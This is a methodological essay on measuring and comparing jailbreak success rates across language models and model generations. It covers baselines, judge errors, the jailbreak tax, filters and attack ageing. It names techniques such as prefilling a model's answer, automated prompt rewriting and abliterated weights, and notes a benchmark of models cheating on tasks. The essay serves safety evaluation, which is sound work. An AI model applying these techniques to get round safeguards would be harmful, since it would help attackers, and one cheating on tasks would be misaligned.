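Chouldechova and colleagues found that the code released with papers often omits the calculation of the attack success rate. They add that readers usually can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the researchers logged their data in detail. The tester should record every attempt on its own row, including the failures, and publish the following:

| Item | What it lets others do |
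|---|---|
| Success criterion, with borderline examples | Decide whether a "breach" matches their own concern |
| Request ID, type of harm and severity | Reweight the requests and calculate margins by request |
| Attack family, version, attempt number and conversation ID | Recalculate the rate for another attempt budget or set of attacks |
| Model version, test date and settings | Repeat the test or spot an unequal setup |
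| Each judge's version, instructions, score and verdict | Apply another threshold or voting rule |
| Human labels, and how the tester chose the replies to label | Correct the rate for each model and attack family |
| Empty, cut-off and blocked replies | Check whether the tester counted them as safe |
| Raw and corrected rates, with counts and margins | Check the calculation and combine it with other results |

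In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the researchers kept every judge's verdict on each attempt it reviewed, so anyone with the data can replace the four-out-of-five rule without running the judges again. Keeping individual verdicts also makes it possible to check each judge. One of the three judges the researchers had previously used confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies it reviewed, which a published majority verdict would have hidden.

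The models' replies may be too dangerous to publish. Readers can usually recalculate a breach rate from the request IDs, scores and labels, but they need the replies to check the labels. FAR.AI offers an unredacted version of its report to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, and a tester could share the replies in the same way.

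## Comparing lightly and heavily aligned models

Developers give some models much more safety training than others. Outsiders can't inspect the training, so they usually judge how heavily a model is aligned by its behaviour. A heavily aligned model refuses nearly all base requests, and a lightly aligned one answers many of them. Some models end up lightly aligned by accident, for instance when training on mathematical reasoning weakens their refusals. Even with fair attacks, settings and scoring, comparing a lightly aligned model with a heavily aligned one can mislead in ways that hardly matter when both are aligned to a similar degree. In this section, Finch is lightly aligned and Heron heavily aligned.

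### Breaches that need no attack

Suppose the bank sends both models the same requests, first plainly and then with one attack:

| | Finch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (baseline) | 35% | 2% |
| Under attack | 55% | 40% |
| Difference (lift) | 20 points | 38 points |

Heron has the lower breach rate in both conditions, yet the attack raised its rate by nearly twice as much. The bank can use the rate under attack to estimate how often someone using this technique would get help with fraud. The lift is the number of percentage points the technique adds to the breach rate. A model that answers 90% of plain requests can't have a lift above 10 points, so a model could rank well on lift alone because its developer skipped safety training. The tester should report the breach rate on plain requests, the rate under attack, and the lift.

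Lift is also a net figure, because an attack can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise have answered. Finch's 20 points could come from 20 new breaches per 100 requests, or from 25 new breaches and five new refusals. Results for each request would show how many of each there were.

A low rate of compliance with direct harmful requests is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks. FAR.AI's November 2026 test of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an extreme case. According to *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, a rate that would class it as heavily aligned. When the testers wrote the opening of its answer, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4%. Its safety training seems to have taught it to begin with a refusal, but done little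 to make it stop once an answer was under way.

The baseline also depends on the requests. In December, Arena, a company best known for ranking models by user votes, published a safety test of 15 open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4% of runs with no attack. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests, covering hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. Each model worked on them as an agent with tools, in a sandbox without internet access. The average compliance rate was about 15%, and individual models ranged from 3.6% to 44.2%.

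Arena's 8.4% is 28 times FAR.AI's 0.3%. The two tests used different requests and judges, but the tools in Arena's test may also explain part of the gap. When a model began by using a tool, it complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by replying in words. This doesn't prove that tools weaken refusals, because models may quickly refuse clearly harmful requests in words. There is a similar sign in a joint US and UK government evaluation of the earlier Kimi K3, published by NIST, which found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop software exploits as an agent. "Heavily aligned" therefore describes a model only on a certain kind of request, and the tester should measure the baseline on the same requests, with the same tools, as the attack.

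The attack and the baseline must also be measured over the same number of attempts. Arena ran every request five times, and on average 28.8% of requests had at least one compliant run. An attack that reached 30% on these models in five attempts would have added only 1.2 percentage points, even though it would appear to double the 15% baseline.

### Testing only what a model refuses

Attacking a model only on requests it refuses when asked directly removes the baseline, but if each model gets its own list of requests, the lists differ in severity.

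Suppose two models, Finch and Heron, receive the same 100 requests. Finch refuses the 40 gravest, and Heron refuses those 40 plus 55 milder ones. Against either model, an attack breaks 20% of refusals on grave requests and 60% on mild ones. It therefore succeeds on 8 of Finch's 40 refusals, or 20%. On Heron, it succeeds on 8 grave requests and 33 mild ones, or 43% of its 95 refusals. Heron looks about twice as vulnerable because its extra refusals were on milder requests, where both models' refusals are easier to break.

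There are two ways to put the models on the same list:

| Requests counted | Finch | Heron | What the rate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those each model refuses | 20% | 43% | A different quantity for each model |
| All 100 | 68% | 46% | How often an attacker gets help |
| The 40 that both refuse | 20% | 20% | How well refusals hold on the gravest requests |

The figures for all 100 requests include the 60 that Finch answers without an attack and the five that Heron does, assuming the attacker can still get those answers. The bank should use this row, since it doesn't matter to a fraud victim whether it took an attack to get the answer. A researcher who wants to know whether extra safety training makes refusals harder to break should use the last row. In this example, the extra training made Heron refuse more requests but didn't make its refusals harder to break.

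The shared list contains no mild requests, so it doesn't measure how well Heron's refusals hold on them. Reweighting doesn't help because Finch refuses no mild requests. The list is also limited to requests that the least aligned model refuses. If the bank added a third candidate that refused only ten requests, the comparison of all three would use only those ten.

Randomness also biases the comparison, this time against the lightly aligned model. Suppose Finch has a 30% chance of answering each plain request. Asked 100 requests once each, it refuses about 70, and the tester puts those on the list. If the tester then asks the same 70 again, unchanged, Finch answers about 21 of them, so an attack that did nothing would have a 30% success rate. If Heron had a 2% chance of answering each request, the same attack would have a 2% success rate. The tester can reduce this error by asking each plain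 request several times before deciding that a model refuses it, and can then measure the remaining error by sending the listed requests once more without the attack.

### Differences, ratios and odds

A fall in the breach rate from 40% to 20% and one from 2% to 1% are both a halving. They differ greatly in the number of breaches they prevent. Which one counts as the bigger improvement depends on the scale:

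| Change in breach rate | Difference | Ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | 20 points | 2 | 0.98 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | 2 | 0.70 |
| 99% to 98% | 1 point | 1.01 | 0.70 |

The difference in breach rates is the natural measure for someone who has to deal with the consequences. Over 10,000 fraud attempts, the first change prevents 2,000 breaches and the second prevents 100.

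The ratio shows how much the attacker's effort changes. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the first breach takes 1/p attempts on average. That average rises from 2.5 to 5 in the first row and from 50 to 100 in the second, so the effort doubles in both. But the ratio depends on whether the tester counts breaches or refusals. The developer in the second row could accurately report either that breaches had halved or that refusals had risen from 98% to 99%.

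Log-odds avoid that ambiguity. The odds of a breach are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Counting refusals instead of breaches only changes the sign, which is why the last two rows of the table match. This makes log-odds convenient for a statistical model that adjusts for several factors, such as severity and attack family. Few readers can picture a change of 0.70 in log-odds, though, so the tester should convert the results back into breach rates.

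Which model an attack seems to hurt more can depend on the scale used to measure the change. If an attack takes Finch from 20% to 50% and Heron from 1% to 10%, the difference is larger for Finch (30 points against 9), but the ratio (10 against 2.5) and the change in log-odds (2.4 against 1.4) are larger for Heron. No one scale is correct in general, so the tester should choose one when writing the claim, before seeing which model each scale makes look better, and report the underlying rates with the claim.

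Ratios of small rates are also imprecise. With 1,000 separate requests per model, measured rates of 40% and 20% give a ratio of 2, with a 95% range of about 1.7 to 2.3. Rates of 2% and 1% (20 breaches and 10) give the same ratio, but the range is about 0.9 to 4.3. Because that range includes 1, the result doesn't establish which model is safer.

### False alarms at low rates

A heavily aligned model produces few real breaches, so a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of breaches and wrongly flags 3% of safe replies, for both models. The judge-error formula given earlier then turns a true breach rate of 1% on Heron into a measured rate of 3.9%, and a true rate of 40% on Finch into 37.8%. Heron's measured rate is almost four times its true rate, while Finch's is slightly too low. This shrinks the ratio between the two models from 40 to less than 10.

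This happens even though the judge's error rates are the same for both models, so it is a separate problem from a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than on the other.

Comparing two heavily aligned models is harder still. With the same judge, true rates of 0.1% and 1% appear as 3.1% and 3.9%. The tenfold difference almost disappears because no model can be expected to score much below the judge's false-positive rate.

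Some measured breach rates are now so low that a small scoring error can greatly change the ratio between them. On a test of safeguards against chemical-weapons misuse, Gray Swan reports that a single attempt has a 1.4% chance of breaching OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaching Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a ratio of about 4. There is no particular reason to think that Gray Swan's scoring is inaccurate. But if it wrongly flagged just 1% of safe replies as breaches and missed no real ones, the true rates would be about 0.4% and 4.7%, and the ratio would be about 12. The difference would stay at about 4.3 percentage points. So a reader who relies on the ratio between two low rates needs to know the judge's false-positive rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

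A person can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged reply, which takes little work where false alarms distort the breach rate most. In 1,000 replies from Heron, the judge flags about 39, of which 30 are false alarms. Checking them leaves nine confirmed breaches, or 0.9%. The same check on Finch means reading 378 replies and leaves 360 breaches, or 36%. Both rates are a tenth too low because the judge missed a tenth of the breaches, but the ratio between them is back to 40. Checking only the heavily aligned model would bias the comparison in its favour.

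A very low measured rate also limits how often the judge can have wrongly flagged safe replies. FAR.AI's judge flagged only 0.3% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's replies to direct requests, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.3% of the safe ones. This limit applies only to plain refusals. Replies under attack are often stranger, and the judge may make more mistakes on them.

### Answers that are no use to the attacker

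Lightly aligned models are often less capable, although there are many exceptions. A weak model may comply with a harmful request but get the answer wrong. It then has a high breach rate but does little damage. If the judge counts only correct and usable answers as breaches, the same model has a low breach rate and looks safe because of its low capability rather than its safety training.

An attack can also damage a capable model's answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with harmless questions, since it is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 models and made them refuse questions about biology or mathematics, either through standing instructions or through extra training. They then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and compared the accuracy with that of the original models:

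jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

Accuracy under the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answers, so a jailbreak that rarely works can still have a tax of zero.

The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt, accuracy fell by as much as 91%, to about 8%. The researchers had told the second model to change only the text around the question. An attack that fills the prompt with example dialogues had almost no effect on accuracy. Across the eight attacks, how often a jailbreak worked did not predict how much it reduced accuracy.

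The wrong answers can look convincing. In one example, the model correctly calculated a 20-kilogram difference in a problem about cargo. When the cargo was changed to contraband, it refused to answer. Under a jailbreak, it gave a detailed explanation but reached the wrong answer, 7 kilograms. A judge checking for compliance would count that as a breach.

Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training by rewording math problems to mention subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking. The model refused most of these. Two of the attacks got it to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26%. The researchers used problems about subjects such as unicorns and magic potions as the baseline, to separate the effect of the attack from that of the odd wording.

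The size of the tax depends partly on the test. The biology questions had four options, so a model reduced to guessing would still get about 25% right. For the 70B model, a drop from 79.2% to that level would be a tax of 68%, whereas guessing on the mathematics problems would mean a tax close to 100%. Testers therefore shouldn't compare taxes measured on different kinds of questions.

In 2025, the jailbreak tax did not seem to shrink with model size, as it was about as high on the 405-billion-parameter Llama as on the 8-billion one. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with five sets of biology questions, found that the tax shrank as the models became more capable. Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort lost very little under nearly all of the attacks. Performance still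 fell on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test with agents. The paper concludes that developers should not count on the tax as a safeguard without testing the particular model, jailbreak and task.

We can therefore no longer assume that the tax is equal when comparing a lightly aligned model with a heavily aligned one. It may be large for a weak, lightly aligned model and negligible for a strong, heavily aligned one. In that case, the second model would be much more dangerous even if both were breached equally often.

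One way to include ability is to multiply. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* estimates a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on questions related to biological weapons times its compliance rate on harmful biology requests. It then compares the result before and after removing the model's safeguards. Applied to the bank's models, the method might give this:

| | Finch | Heron |
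|---|---|---|
| Breach rate under attack | 60% | 25% |
| Accuracy on related harmless tasks | 30% | 90% |
| Product | 18% | 22.5% |
| Product if the attack halves Heron's accuracy | 18% | 11% |

Heron complies less than half as often as Finch but still gives slightly more useful help, unless the attack makes its answers less accurate. Evaluators therefore have to measure accuracy under the same attack they use to measure the breach rate.

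The product is only a rough guide, because it assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it answers as on those it refuses, and because answering test questions is not the same as helping with a whole task. The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that weak safeguards and high ability don't always go together. Its safeguards allowed help with exploits, but on a simulated attack on a corporate network it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. A single score would not distinguish the weakness in its safeguards from a limit on ability that the next version might not have. It is better to publish the two figures separately, alongside the product.

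### Refusing harmless requests

A heavily aligned model may have a low breach rate partly because it over-refuses, rejecting harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Artificial Analysis allows for this in its Safety Index, which combines five tests. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests about the same type of harm that it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out subjects where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias, or depends heavily on context, such as privacy.

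The ranking of two models can depend on how much weight is given to refusing harmful requests rather than answering harmless ones. Suppose Finch refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones, while Heron refuses 99% and answers 70%. On a weighted average, Finch wins if refusing harmful requests carries two thirds of the weight (91.7 against 89.3), and Heron wins if it carries 90% (96.1 against 90.5). They tie at about 74%. A bank whose customers often ask how to recognise a scam might reasonably choose a lower weight than a government worried about nerve agents, and both need the two rates reported separately to apply their own weights.

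The harmless requests also have to be difficult enough to separate the models. XSTest, a widely used set of 450 prompts, pairs harmless questions that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best ones. Two models with near-perfect scores could still differ a lot on harmless requests from a fraud investigator or a chemist, so the tester should write new harmless requests close to the boundary of what the policy allows.

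### The model or the product

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, including any filters that block harmful requests or replies. It runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. It aims to simulate what a motivated attacker could do with each model, and an attacker would have no reason to add a filter to an open-weight model.

That is a sensible rule for comparing what attackers can get, but it doesn't compare safety training. Suppose a filter stops 80% of breaches on whichever model it protects:

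| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 30% | 15% |
| With the filter | 6% | 3% |

Under the index's rule, the closed model scores 6% and the open one 15%, although the open model has better safety training and would have the lower breach rate if a bank hosted it behind the same filter. The rule also affects over-refusal, because filters sometimes block harmless requests, and these blocks count only against closed models in the harmless half of the index.

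The best argument for testing whole products is that people use and attack products. If a filter reliably stops an attack, it makes little difference to potential victims that the model behind it would have complied. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests whole products. Outsiders often have no alternative, as when Anthropic's systems blocked FAR.AI's plain requests to Claude Fable 5. The weakness of a product test is that the developer can change a filter at any time, so the result may not hold after the test date.

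Bare models matter most when anyone can download them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* notes that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see who is using it, but can't recall an open one. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, on the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adds that the developer can't patch copies already released. Once someone shares a fixed attack that works, people with little skill can reuse it indefinitely.

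Testing models without filters also helps researchers learn whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. If a product's filter blocks every attack, the results reveal little about the model's safety training. The filter may also have been trained on those attacks.

People also circulate "abliterated" versions of open models, which have had their refusals removed and are less protected than even the bare model as released. The Combating Terrorism Center found almost no guardrails on these versions. If an attacker can get one, the original model's breach rate hardly matters, and it is more useful to ask how much the model can do.

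Testers who can run both versions should change only the filter between them. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared two configurations of Kimi K3. One ran on the developer's own service with reasoning on and the provider's filter active. The other ran the official weights on a third party's servers with reasoning off and no filter. Any gap between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. Running all four combinations of filter and reasoning on one host would separate the effects, as in these invented breach rates:

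| | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 5% | 9% |
| Reasoning off | 24% | 30% |

The full table shows that the filter lowers the breach rate by 4 to 6 points, while reasoning lowers it by 19 to 21. A tester who had only the 5% and 30% figures might credit the filter with the whole 25-point difference. Testers outside the company can't switch off the filter in a closed product, but they can record whether each refusal was the model's own reply or an error or block message. If nearly all of Heron's refusals were blocks, the bank would know that Heron's safety depended on a filter and that it should retest whenever the filter changed.

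## Comparing successive model generations

Developers often report that a new model resists attacks better than the one it replaces. Even if this is true for every attack tested, it may not hold for attacks that nobody has tried yet, because the developer could have trained the new model on anything published before its training ended.

### How attacks age

Suppose researchers publish a jailbreak in March. A model from January can't have learned to resist it in training, but a successor trained that summer could have. If the jailbreak works on 40% of requests to the older model and 5% to the newer one, the newer model may be better at recognising disguised requests in general, or it may only have learned to recognise this disguise. A tester who used the same attacks every year could measure steady progress even if new attacks worked as well as ever.

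Developers respond to the attacks they know about, sometimes quickly. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company extended GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover more of the universal jailbreaks that its automated red teaming had found. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had a filter in place to block the technique behind the export-control dispute less than three weeks after the government acted.

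OpenAI fixed one weakness even faster. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that used requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the product's separate filters turned off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. An updated variant then refused every request. OpenAI may have restored the model's caution about screening evasion in general, or only about requests like these. Testing the updated variant with new requests on the same subject would help show which.

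An attack can also become less effective on newer models when nobody has trained them against it. If its author refined the wording on one model, the attack may depend on quirks that the next model doesn't share. An old attack can also work better on a newer model. For example, GPT-4 could read encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

In May 2026, FAR.AI found that an attack made for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked without changes on the new model. This result is easier to interpret than the failure of an old attack, which may be due to general progress or to training against that attack. If the attack still works, neither was enough to stop it, although one success is little evidence of how the model would do against other attacks.

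### Crossing models with attacks

To separate general progress from specific training, the tester has to run old and fresh attacks on both the old and the new model. Suppose the bank uses a model called Heron 1, and its developer releases Heron 2. The bank has a set of old attacks, which people published after Heron 1's training but before Heron 2's. Its red team also writes a fresh set after both releases and keeps it private. The bank sends the same 200 fraud requests in every combination, with the same attempt budget and judge:

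| | Heron 1 | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | 40% | 5% |
| Fresh attacks | 45% | 30% |

Heron 1 had no training against either set of attacks, so its two breach rates indicate how strong the sets are. The fresh attacks are only slightly stronger (45% against 40%). That difference is too small to explain why they breach Heron 2 six times as often as the old attacks do.

Heron 2's 5% breach rate reflects both any general improvement and whatever the model learned about these particular attacks. It could not have learned the fresh attacks, so its 30% breach rate on those is the better guide to how often a new method could succeed.

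In the fresh row, the breach rate falls from 45% to 30%, so 15 percentage points of improvement carry over to new attacks. The rate falls by 35 points on the old attacks. The other 20 points are progress against known attacks only, which still has some value because many attackers copy what they find online. If Heron 2's resistance to the old attacks had carried over completely, the fresh ones would have breached it on only about 45% × (5 ÷ 40) = 5.6% of requests, instead of 30%.

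The share of the improvement that carried over depends on the scale. It is 43% in percentage points (15 ÷ 35) but 25% in log-odds, where a fall from 40% to 5% counts for more. The bank should publish all four rates and use the 15-point difference as its main result. If the results in each cell are independent, that difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the 20-point gap between the rows has a margin of about 12. Using the same requests throughout will usually narrow both margins.

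Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the red team wrote the fresh attacks. People tend to practise on the newest model, and attacks refined on Heron 2 would make it look worse than it is, while attacks refined on Heron 1 would make Heron 2 look better than it is. To avoid this bias, the team could divide its time equally between the models or practise on neither.

The dates of the old attacks matter too. If the attacks had appeared before Heron 1's training, its developer might have trained both models on them, and Heron 1's 40% would no longer indicate how strong the attacks are.

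### Linking more than two generations

A fresh set becomes an old one when the next model arrives, so the tester needs a new set for each generation. These sets will differ in strength. Running each fresh set on the previous model as well as the latest one makes it possible to allow for that:

| Attack set | Heron 1 | Heron 2 | Heron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written after Heron 2's release | 45% | 30% | – |
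| Written after Heron 3's release | – | 36% | 24% |

The later attacks breach Heron 2 on 36% of requests and Heron 3 on 24%, a fall of a third. Comparing each model only with the attacks of its own time would suggest a fall of just a fifth, because the earlier attacks are weaker and breach Heron 2 on 30% of requests.

The rate also fell by a third from Heron 1 to Heron 2. Multiplying the two ratios gives (30 ÷ 45) × (24 ÷ 36) = 0.44, so fresh attacks should breach Heron 3 a little under half as often as Heron 1. This assumes that the ratio between two models stays about the same for attacks of different strengths. The tester can check this assumption by dividing the attacks into weaker and stronger groups.

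The calculation needs the 36%, and the bank can't measure that if the developer withdraws Heron 2 before the later attacks are ready.

### Running the comparison

In practice, a tester who wants to follow a series of models should do the following:

1. Keep a fixed set of attacks and never change it, so that there is one continuous record.
2. Write a fresh set for each round, and hold back a random half of it for the next round.
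3. Run all the models within the same few weeks, with one version of the judge.
4. Record the exact version of each model, the date, the settings and any filters.
5. Find out when developers plan to withdraw older models, and run the fresh set on them before then.
6. Repeat a small check regularly to catch changes to hosted models.

The half held back in step 2 directly measures ageing. Suppose the bank sends one half to Heron 2 this year and both halves to Heron 3 next year. If Heron 3's breach rate is 10% on the half that the developer's servers had already received and 28% on the other, the developer has probably trained against the first half.

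Testers may have to write new attack sets quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If a tester published an attack in September, the company's top model about ten weeks later could already have been trained on it.

### One name, several versions

A name such as "Gemini 4" does not identify exactly which model a tester attacked. Gray Swan's tracker lists three Gemini 4 models, dated between 10 and 18 November, and their results can differ widely. In a test of how often models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, Gray Swan measured 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon.

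Even a full model name can cover several saved versions, or checkpoints. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer checkpoint of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than the one in its earlier reports. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. This test measured ability, but breach rates can also change between checkpoints.

Filters can change while the model stays the same. Here is what happened to Claude Fable 5 in its first two months:

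| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the model |
| 1 July | The model returns after its suspension, with a new cybersecurity filter |
| Week of 13 July | FAR.AI tests it and finds no universal jailbreaks |
| 7 August | The press reports that Anthropic has cut its biology blocks by about 85% |

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports the August change. Anthropic wanted fewer false alarms but still blocked work with both helpful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The breach rate in biology may not have risen. But FAR.AI's result applies to the stricter filter, so anyone comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 would need to know which filter was active in each test.

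A tester can detect a change like this with a small set of harmless questions. If the filter blocks 20 of 100 harmless biology questions one week, an 85% cut in blocks would leave about three the next. A change in the breach rate itself is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a rise from 20% to 35%, the tester needs about 135 independent requests before the change and 135 after it.

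The reply may come from a different model than the one the tester chose. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Fable 5.1, explains that Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests to a fallback model. In July, Fable 5's fallback was the older Opus 4.8. The post adds that every successful break in the attack tests from Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card occurred on the fallback model.

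If so, those breaches matter to anyone comparing products, since the attacker got the help, but they are not evidence that Fable 5.1's own safety training failed. A researcher who compared Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 without checking which model had replied might partly be comparing Opus 4.8 with itself. Testers should therefore log which model gave each reply, if the service reports it.

### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

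Timm and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4.3 for FAR.AI's leaderboard in the week of 29 June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. Their expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, it found a similar number or more for Grok 4.5, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. These results support the claim that Grok 4.5 is safer than Grok 4.3 against these attacks in biology, but not in chemistry, explosives, cyberattacks, or radiological and nuclear threats.

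The biology result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two versions were equally vulnerable and the ten jailbreaks were independent, all ten differences would be in the same direction about once in 500 tries (2 × 0.5¹⁰). But the jailbreaks may not be independent. If they share a building block, a single new filter could have stopped all ten.

The size of the improvement is also unclear, because a count of universal jailbreaks depends on a threshold. The count would fall from ten to zero whether each attack's success rate dropped from 76% with Grok 4.3 to 74% with Grok 4.5, or from 95% to zero. Average breach rates in biology for the two versions would distinguish these cases.

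Both versions used their highest reasoning level, but Grok 4.3's replies were limited to 8,192 tokens and Grok 4.5's to 30,000. Timm and colleagues saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases, so the difference in limits probably doesn't explain Grok 4.5's results in the other domains.

FAR.AI filled one row of the crossed design's table, with attacks that were neither clearly old nor clearly new. Most were new wordings and combinations of published techniques, which xAI could have trained either version to resist. xAI's servers had also received attacks from the same pools during the first round of tests. Two weeks is a short time to retrain a model, but it may be enough to adjust a filter. A second row, with attacks from a new family, would show whether the progress in biology extends beyond known techniques.

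The same search can't rank the Claude or GPT generations because it found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models may be much more robust, slightly more robust or even less robust than the older ones. Only a stronger attack, such as an adaptive one, could reveal a difference.

### Developers' comparisons with their own models

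OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks does show a difference between its models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59% of these requests and GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5%, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is close to the invented fall from 40% to 5% on old attacks, and here too it is unclear whether the improvement would hold on fresh ones.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the company's confidence to offline tests and to a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation. Developers should fix the weaknesses their testers find, but afterwards those testers' attacks are no longer a fair sample of the attacks new testers would find. If the 91.5% comes from attacks that guided the fixes, it belongs in the crossed table's row for old attacks. An outside team could fill the row for new ones by attacking both models with new methods.

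GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of OpenAI's jailbreak requests, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because FAR.AI attacked the whole product, including the filters outside the model. The attacks were also different, and FAR.AI's 75% bar excludes any attack that works on only some requests. OpenAI had put much of its work on GPT-5.6 into the filters, whereas for Astra it invested more in the model's own refusals. Comparing refusals alone therefore favours Astra, and the gap between the two finished products may be smaller than the refusal rates of 59% and 91.5% suggest.

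In SecureBio's assessment, by contrast, every variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with production safeguards refused the screening-evasion requests throughout, but the early variant's own refusals were weaker than those of earlier models. Testing both layers revealed this decline, which the filters would have hidden in a test of the product alone.

Reasoning settings are another possible source of mismatch. OpenAI runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning level it deploys because that covers most use, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol at the medium and high levels. If the lowest level involves more reasoning in one generation than in the next, even OpenAI's own tests would compare the two models under different conditions. The August document also means that "GPT-5.6" covers more than one version, so the 59% figure should be reported with a date as well as the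 model's name.

The tests change from one document to the next. OpenAI's September system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections for static and multi-turn jailbreak evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October update on two related models, lists a separate section only for multi-turn evaluations. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that it updated its multi-turn test suite on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats, and that the model performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6.

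Updating a test is sensible because attacks become outdated. It causes a problem only if the developer compares the new model's score on the new test with the old model's score on the old one. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 had a breach rate of 10% on the old test and would have 20% on a harder new one. If Sonnet 5 had a rate of 10% on the new test, the breach rate would seem unchanged, even though it was half of Sonnet 4.6's rate on that test. The developer can avoid this by running the older model on the new test too, and the system card should make clear whether this was done.

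Some results count against the developer's newer model, which makes them more convincing. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests made in a single message slightly worse than its other recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, on multi-turn tests. Anthropic used its standard set of evaluations, and any familiarity with that set should have helped the newer model, so the evaluations' age can't explain the decline. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on claude.ai improved the model's responses, so users there may have seen a smaller difference.

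A fair comparison of Anthropic's model generations also has to stay within one product line, either Fable or Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Comparing Mythos 5.1 with Fable 5.2 would mix the effect of a new generation with the effect of those safeguards.

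Published scores can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a change log that begins two days after release and includes corrections to several results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log. Anyone who cites a score from either card should give the date of the version they used.

Gray Swan's benchmarks provide a comparison for Gemini 4 that doesn't depend on Google's choice of tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and runs them on each new release, and its tests of chemical and biological safeguards cover 54 models. In biology, a single attempt has a 6.2% chance of breaching Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

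A benchmark like this is a good fixed set, although testing a hosted model gives its developer the items. Gray Swan's public competitions produce new attacks on many models over the same two weeks, which is close to a fresh row. If Gray Swan entered each developer's latest model alongside its predecessor and randomly assigned attackers to them, it could fill both rows of the crossed table.

### Government figures on expert time

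The best-known government figure for progress between model generations comes from AISI, which found that the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

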